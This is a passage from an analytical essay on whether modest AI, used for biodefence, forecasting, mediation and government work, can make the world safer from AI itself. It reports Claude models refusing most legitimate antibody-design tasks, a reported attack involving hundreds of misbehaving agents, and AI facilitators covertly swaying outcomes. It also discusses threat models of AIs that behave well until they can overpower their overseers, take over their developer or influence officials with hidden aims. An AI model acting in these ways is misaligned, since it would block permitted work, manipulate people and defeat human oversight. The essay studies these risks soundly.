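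AI agents don't always do better than older software. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), Claude and GPT models improved an antibody over ten rounds of 50 new versions each. They did about as well as an established statistical method, with predicted binding strengths within a factor of about 1.5. A computer model provided all the scores, so nobody knows how well the antibodies would work in a laboratory. A company that already has good design software may gain less from AI agents than the Virtual Lab's results suggest.

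The human immune system is a harder test. According to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, researchers have now tested in people a vaccine with a main ingredient that AI designed from start to finish, which nobody had done before. The University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax intended the vaccine to protect against a whole group of coronaviruses, including variants that don't exist yet. The 39 volunteers tolerated it well, but their immune responses were modest and varied. All had already received COVID-19 vaccines, which makes the result hard to interpret.

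### Why fast design does not mean a fast vaccine

COVID-19 vaccine development was an extreme case of the bottleneck problem. Developers designed the vaccines without AI agents, and the RNA biologist Coller notes in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that they had a candidate within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain and the United States issued their first authorizations in December, roughly 330 days later. If design took a week, an AI that did it instantly would have shortened the whole process by only about 2 per cent.

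Testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers usually compare vaccinated volunteers with unvaccinated ones and wait until enough of them have caught the disease. If the researchers need E infections among n unvaccinated volunteers, each with a probability r of infection per month, they have to wait about

E / (n × r) months

A trial with 10,000 such volunteers and a monthly infection risk of 0.5 per cent would take two months to record 100 infections. If better forecasts let researchers recruit people where the risk is 1 per cent, it would take one month. AI can therefore shorten a trial by predicting where an outbreak will spread, and it can write trial plans, check data and prepare applications to regulators. But it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster, and some side effects take time to appear.

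CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days after a germ that could cause a pandemic is identified. The biotechnology company Ainnocence (2026) cites modelling by Imperial College London which suggests that a vaccine that fast could have prevented 8 million deaths from COVID-19. Meeting the goal would have required saving about 230 days, and faster design could have saved only a few of them.

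The rest has to come from testing and manufacturing, mostly through work people do before an outbreak. Developers can keep ready a vaccine technology that needs only a new genetic sequence, and test it in advance on related viruses. Governments can pay for factories before anyone knows which vaccine will work, as the United States did in 2020 through Operation Warp Speed. Coller wants a permanent version of the programme, even though it might go unused for decades.

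### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

The Bundibugyo outbreak shows roughly how far the world still is from the 100-day goal, even though the early response was fast. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency 12 days after it learned of the first cases, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). Researchers gave volunteers the first doses of experimental vaccines 80 days after the DRC reported its first case. The University of Oxford's vaccine went from concept to clinic in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*.

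*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported in May that CEPI was using GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, to speed up vaccine development, including for this outbreak. It is unclear how much time this saved. The Oxford vaccine's developers attributed their speed to years of earlier research and close collaboration, and they used the same technology as in Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine.

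Even so, the first test of whether the Oxford vaccine prevents the disease began only on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 197 days after the WHO declared the emergency. The manufacturer already had about 620,000 doses when the safety trials started, so for about four months doses were available without evidence that they protected anyone. During that time, confirmed cases in the DRC rose from about 2,500 to more than 12,100, and deaths to nearly 6,000.

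The trial offers vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients, an approach that Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* calls ring vaccination. These contacts have an unusually high risk of infection, which raises r in the formula and should give an answer sooner. The trial began in October with an older vaccine against a related virus. The Oxford vaccine was added after WHO advisers reviewed its early results and the DRC's regulator approved it.

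Some of the delay goes back much further. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007 but considered it rare and gave priority to vaccines against another Ebola virus. The Standard's *Race Against Ebola* adds that uncertain demand discouraged manufacturers from investing in vaccines for the less common strains. When people finally wanted a Bundibugyo vaccine, Oxford had one ready for volunteers in eight weeks, so lack of interest seems to have been a bigger obstacle than scientific difficulty. Modest AI could help a lot by making it cheap to prepare vaccine designs for dozens of neglected viruses before anyone needs them, although somebody would still have to pay for animal studies and safety trials.

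Governments have begun to fund AI for biodefence, and they are putting much of the effort into the earlier stages of the work. ARPA-H is offering Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to $30 million for an AI system that generates antibodies. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. According to the government's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute computing, model access and technical support, which could provide a great deal of AI labour but won't pay the nurses needed to run a vaccine trial.

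Distribution depends even more on money and trust. Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Fierce Biotech that most countries cannot afford antibody treatments, which require repeated infusions. Vaccines are cheaper, but people may refuse them. Richard Hatchett, the head of CEPI, warns in Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) that hostility to vaccines could reduce their use in future pandemics. The US government has also cancelled more than $700 million in funding for a bird flu vaccine, and CEPI then contributed $54.3 million. AI can plan deliveries and answer people's questions, but cheaper vaccine design is unlikely to persuade a government that doesn't want the vaccine.

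### Whether AI also helps attackers

AI that helps defenders may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps beginners. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet alone. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

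Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly every procedure. Combining the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

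The result is only mildly reassuring. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that the best AI could do, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. In June 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US policymakers, made AI one of its technology priorities. It holds, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens. Both findings may be right, because good guidance doesn't give a beginner hands-on skill.

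Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can get more out of AI because they recognize wrong answers and know what to ask next. That should favour defence as long as most skilled biologists work on protecting people. But it also means that we can learn little about skilled attackers from a trial with beginners.

Safeguards against misuse also hinder defenders. In Alpman and colleagues' antibody experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 refused between 38 and 60 per cent of the design tasks, depending on the set-up, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused nearly all. The GPT models refused none. Developers can partly avoid this problem by giving approved researchers special access, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind.

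A deliberate attack could also be harder to stop than a natural outbreak. Coller points out that the 100-day goal assumes a natural germ that begins to spread in one place. With an engineered germ, the first sign might be patients who are already ill, and the disease could have spread worldwide by day 100. This makes masks, filters and far-ultraviolet light more important, because people can have them in place before an attack.

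### Whether biodefence makes the world safer from AI

Biodefence fits Christiano's picture better than most other work he wants AI to do. Many people and AI systems can each improve one part of it, laboratories and trials can check the results, and the improvements would save lives even if no AI ever turned against humanity. Reliably stopping pandemics within 100 days would be a transformative benefit, achieved without any improbable feat. The 2026 Ebola outbreak shows that the world can't do this yet, and that the main obstacles are no longer in design.

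But biodefence does not stop a careless developer from building a dangerous AI, so it fails Yudkowsky's test. It closes one route to catastrophe, and a capable AI may have others, such as attacking computer networks or gradually taking over its own developer. Unlike a natural virus, a hostile AI can respond to a good vaccine by switching to a cyberattack. Suppose an AI has three equally good ways to disempower humanity and biodefence completely blocks one of them. The risk falls by a third if the AI chooses without knowing which one is blocked, but hardly at all if it knows.

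An attacker with fewer options would find it harder to switch to another method. For a terrorist group with AI help, or an AI only slightly more capable than human experts, a biological attack might be the only realistic way to kill on a huge scale. Good biodefence could stop such an attacker, and so widen Carlsmith's sweet spot. It is therefore most useful during the period when modest AI is supposed to make the world safer. The filters, factories and trial networks would have to be ready by then, and they take far longer to build than an AI takes to design an antibody.

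## Institutional capacity: whether better-equipped institutions can restrain a careless developer

Governments, companies and international bodies might be able to stop a careless developer if they have the institutional capacity to do so, meaning the ability to see the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

Much of the work of restraining a careless developer is ordinary office work, which suits modest AI. Carlsmith expects AI to help developers understand the consequences of going ahead with a risky system, and to help governments design export controls and domestic rules. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) similarly argues that people should deliberately speed up AI applications that improve judgement, help groups coordinate or reduce particular dangers. So far, the measured results get weaker as the work moves from identifying a risk to acting on it.

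### Seeing the risk

Forecasting is a good test of AI's judgement because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Carlsmith also notes that checking forecasts against events gives developers clear, numerical feedback for training. AI has improved at forecasting very quickly.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions in spring 2026. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −1.25, with a plausible range from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might have been better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

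Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the best bot alone, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. This suggests that simply running more systems may not improve judgement.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man in Texas built the winning AI in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked at most four months ahead.

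Another comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable with time.

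The lower cost of AI forecasts may matter more to governments than whether humans or AIs forecast slightly better. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the forecasting company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A small regulator could therefore ask hundreds of questions it could never afford to put to people, such as where a new data centre will open or whether a company will release a model before finishing its safety tests.

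#### Questions that matter for restraint

A government deciding whether to restrict a developer needs a forecast that compares what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in futures where a government restricts AI. A causal forecast estimates what difference the restriction itself makes, which can be the opposite of what the conditional forecast suggests.

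Suppose that alarming and calm years are equally common, that governments mostly restrict AI in alarming ones, and that a restriction always halves the chance of a serious accident. With some invented figures:

| Kind of year | How often governments restrict AI | Chance of an accident with a restriction | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Calm | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
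| Both together | 45% | 18% | 11% |

An accurate conditional forecast would give a higher probability of accidents in years with a restriction, and a careless minister might conclude that restrictions are harmful. AI could help by working through many more combinations of circumstances than a person could. At least one company tries this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

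The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to study the difference. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to observe its effect directly. The game is much simpler than politics, but it may at least show whether AI can tell the two kinds of question apart.

According to the same essay, the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

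This may be one long run of related mistakes, which would not prove much about the next forecast. Or good forecasters' habit of starting from how often similar things happened in the past may fail in a field changing as fast as AI. Telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

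AI forecasting is now good enough to be useful to an ordinary ministry, but it is least proven on questions that are conditional, causal, long-term or about AI. The question of whether inspections of large training runs would reduce the risk of catastrophe over ten years has all four of these features.

People also have to use the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them. Preseen's co-founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, because they can act fast when they see a profit. A competing firm, Mantic, has worked for the British government. But regulators can't act on a forecast as quickly as hedge funds can, because they have to persuade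 other people first.

### Agreeing on a response

Public consultation is often slow. The United States once spent 20 years revising its rules for allocating donated kidneys, with repeated rounds of comments from patients and doctors. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case to ask what AI could do for such a process. Several of them had helped build the best-known AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion.

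Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible joint statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses those predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The group criticizes the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms included.

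The researchers tested the system on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more than 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after using it. It first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, then gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism. Tessler and colleagues think its main advantage is that it is quick, fair and able to serve many groups at once, not that it might mediate better than any human, which puts it close to the definition of modest AI.

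Choosing the best of 32 drafts is only mild optimization, but the system selects for predicted approval, and people may approve of a statement because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection from Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, since people should be free to reason together without being steered towards agreement.

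#### Putting scattered information together

Sometimes a group fails because each member knows something that the others don't. The 9/11 Commission found that several US agencies held separate clues to the plot, but resistance to sharing information kept anyone from putting them together. A dangerous AI project could go unnoticed in the same way if a chip seller knew about an unusual order, an electricity company knew about a sudden rise in demand, and a former employee knew the aim of the work, but none of them shared it.

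Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could help with a small version of this problem. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person saw some information shared with the whole group and some that nobody else had, and the private information made each person favour a different candidate. The group could find the best candidate only by combining their information.

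In two thirds of the groups, an AI followed the conversation. After each new message, it scored how much the group would gain from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for another candidate, and it sent a message only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It was not told which candidate was right. Of the 92 groups with the AI, 52 unanimously chose the right candidate (56.5 per cent), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (32.6 per cent). The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

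This is a large improvement from very modest help. Part of it may come from greater unanimity, since groups with AI were much more likely to vote together and the researchers counted a decision as correct only if all three members made it. But when the AI wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more of their private information about the right candidate, an average of 2.3 items instead of 1.7. More than two in five groups with AI still failed.

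#### When people want different things

Participants in that experiment had no reason to hide anything, since they would all earn a bonus if they agreed on the right candidate. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a question without a right answer. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake across the study. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

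Of two studies with 879 people in total, one compared different AI models and the other compared two styles of AI facilitation with none. AI did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having it, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

In these two experiments, AI therefore did better at getting people to pool facts than at reconciling their preferences. Agreements to restrain AI need both. Two governments might both fear losing control and still disagree about which should stop first, and each may have military secrets it would never tell a shared mediator.

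A simple model shows where modest AI could still make a difference. Suppose a government that restrains its own developers gains b if a rival government does the same, and loses l if the rival secretly carries on, both compared with not restraining them. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability p, restraint is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × l, or p > l/(b + l)

If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the government has to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will comply. A mediator that found terms that doubled the gain would lower that threshold to about 82 per cent. Better inspections could raise the government's confidence, p, and this may be a more promising job for AI because a good inspection method doesn't require the two sides to like each other. But if a government would do better by cheating even when its rival complied, the gain, b, would be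 negative, so no amount of confidence would be enough and the agreement would need penalties.

### Carrying the response out

Britain has run some of the largest trials of AI in government. From late September to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents, summarizes meetings and searches files. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82 per cent would not want to go back to working without it. A minister called the findings "eye-opening" (UK Parliament, 2025).

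The 26 minutes come from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. Each person chose a range, and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the highest range, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. People are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help. Even if the figure is right, it is about 6 per cent of a working day, and it does not measure what people did with the time.

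One of the participating departments, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked staff to keep a diary of each task, including how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time as lost if staff did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. They also watched a few people do set tasks with or without it.

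In a UK government trial, most uses of Microsoft 365 Copilot saved a little time, especially writing and summarizing, but scheduling meetings and making images took longer. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, staff made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in those who had it.

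This doesn't prove there was no improvement. Only 32 per cent of licence holders returned a usable diary, 11 people took part in the observed tasks, and the department had no direct measure of its total output. The assistants of late 2024 were also far weaker than the agents that now work for days on research problems. But the pattern resembles the one in software, where a huge increase in code led to a much smaller increase in finished products. A ministry may draft a rule in an hour and still spend a year consulting on it and another year in court.

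Policy staff were among those who found Copilot less useful. One said it could pick out the main themes of a document but did poorly when the material was subtle or depended on context. Deciding whether a developer's safety evidence is good enough involves material like that. Newer systems may be much better at it, although the experiments on open-ended alignment research give some reason for doubt.

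Enforcement also depends on powers that software can't supply. A regulator with excellent AI still needs a law that lets it enter a data centre, money to pay its inspectors and a government that will support it against a powerful company. Carlsmith hopes AI will design inspection hardware, which could make such powers easier to grant, especially if it protects trade secrets. He also mentions cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, military force. A state that used AI to disable every dangerous project in the world would be carrying out a pivotal act, and would need the kind of AI that modest contributions were supposed to make unnecessary.

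### The same tools in other hands

AI that summarizes, advises and argues also benefits others besides better institutions. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, AI facilitators shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points without increasing agreement. Participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the outcome.

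The AI favoured particular charities without being told to, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation could deliberately design an assistant to influence people. It could also use AI to write thousands of different objections to a proposed rule. An AI with hidden aims might try to influence officials while helping them prepare for a decision about its own developer. People seem to like AI facilitation whether or not it helps, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it is safe.

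Governments can reduce this problem by consulting several unrelated AI systems and comparing decisions made with and without AI. The tools Carlsmith suggests for detecting manipulation would have to keep up with improvements in AI persuasion.

Like other kinds of capacity, better forecasting helps with restraint only if the people who have it want restraint. A government that can predict its rivals' behaviour more accurately may feel safe enough to make an agreement, or it may see a better opportunity to break one. Preseen's co-founder worries that Russia or China may have better forecasting systems.

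### Whether capacity becomes restraint

None of these trials tested whether an institution with AI could stop a developer who wanted to continue. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano predicted how long concern about the risks would delay AI. He expected three to six months if the risks looked significant but "kind-of-subtle", and one or two years in a typical future where things go badly. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

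He based this mostly on evidence he expected to appear along the way. Testers might find that an AI had a real chance of seizing power, or experiments might show that systems behave well until they can overpower their overseers, and then suddenly overpower them. He thought this would be enough to convince the leading companies. In his view, people objected to slowing down because existing AI posed very little risk, and he agreed with them on that point.

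Alfour doubted that such warnings would do much good. He expected people to dismiss bad behaviour in a laboratory, and expected an AI to avoid behaving badly in the real world until it was strong enough to win. The July attack on Hugging Face counts against the second expectation, since hundreds of agents misbehaved in public long before they could have disempowered anyone. It also fits Christiano's hope that AI can help people understand a warning, because the investigators needed AI to work through the agents' records. But the attack, rather than better forecasting or mediation, prompted their investigation.

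Christiano acknowledged that a clear warning might achieve little. If nobody could fix the danger or say exactly how large it was, the world might pause AI development briefly and then resume. Modest AI could be most useful politically here, by making measurements of risk cheaper and more reliable. Such measurements would not force anybody to stop, but they would make it harder to treat uncertainty as a reason to continue.

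#### Four months

Alfour and Christiano also agreed that much of the delay Christiano predicted would come from the concern of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which were also the leading companies. Christiano's examples were mostly companies of this kind. The delay would therefore depend on who was leading, which matters if a careless developer takes the lead.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so a government can't recall it after release, and users can remove many of its safeguards.

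If the leading companies stopped and open-weight developers continued at the same pace, the open models would catch up in about four months. The leaders could therefore manage roughly Christiano's shorter delay, three to six months, on their own. His longer delay, one to two years, is three to six times the four-month lag and would require restraint from developers who may not share the leaders' concern. The followers might slow down too if they depend on copying the leaders' methods, and the lag may be longer or shorter for dangerous abilities. But a few cautious companies probably could not provide the decades that some people think alignment needs.

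The lag is also a warning period. A dangerous ability will often appear first in a closed model, whose developer can measure it and tell the authorities. They then have about four months before anyone can download something similar. Suppose a government normally takes two months to recognize such a danger, six to agree on a response with its allies and four to enforce it. If AI made recognition immediate and halved the negotiation time, the process would still take seven months because, as with vaccines, speeding up the parts that AI does best leaves the slowest parts in place.

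Yudkowsky would add that four months is no help if the first closed model with the ability is the one that kills everybody. A few months of warning could be very valuable against lesser dangers, such as a model that makes it much easier to break into hospitals' computers. Modest AI could use that time to find and fix the hospitals' security flaws, which could reduce the damage even if nobody stopped the developer.

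To stop the developer in time, governments would have to do most of the work before the warning arrives. They could agree in advance on rules that take effect when tests show that an AI has a specified ability. Modest AI could draft those rules, look for loopholes and rehearse the inspections. But legislatures would still have to pass the rules while the danger was only a forecast, and even the best forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress.
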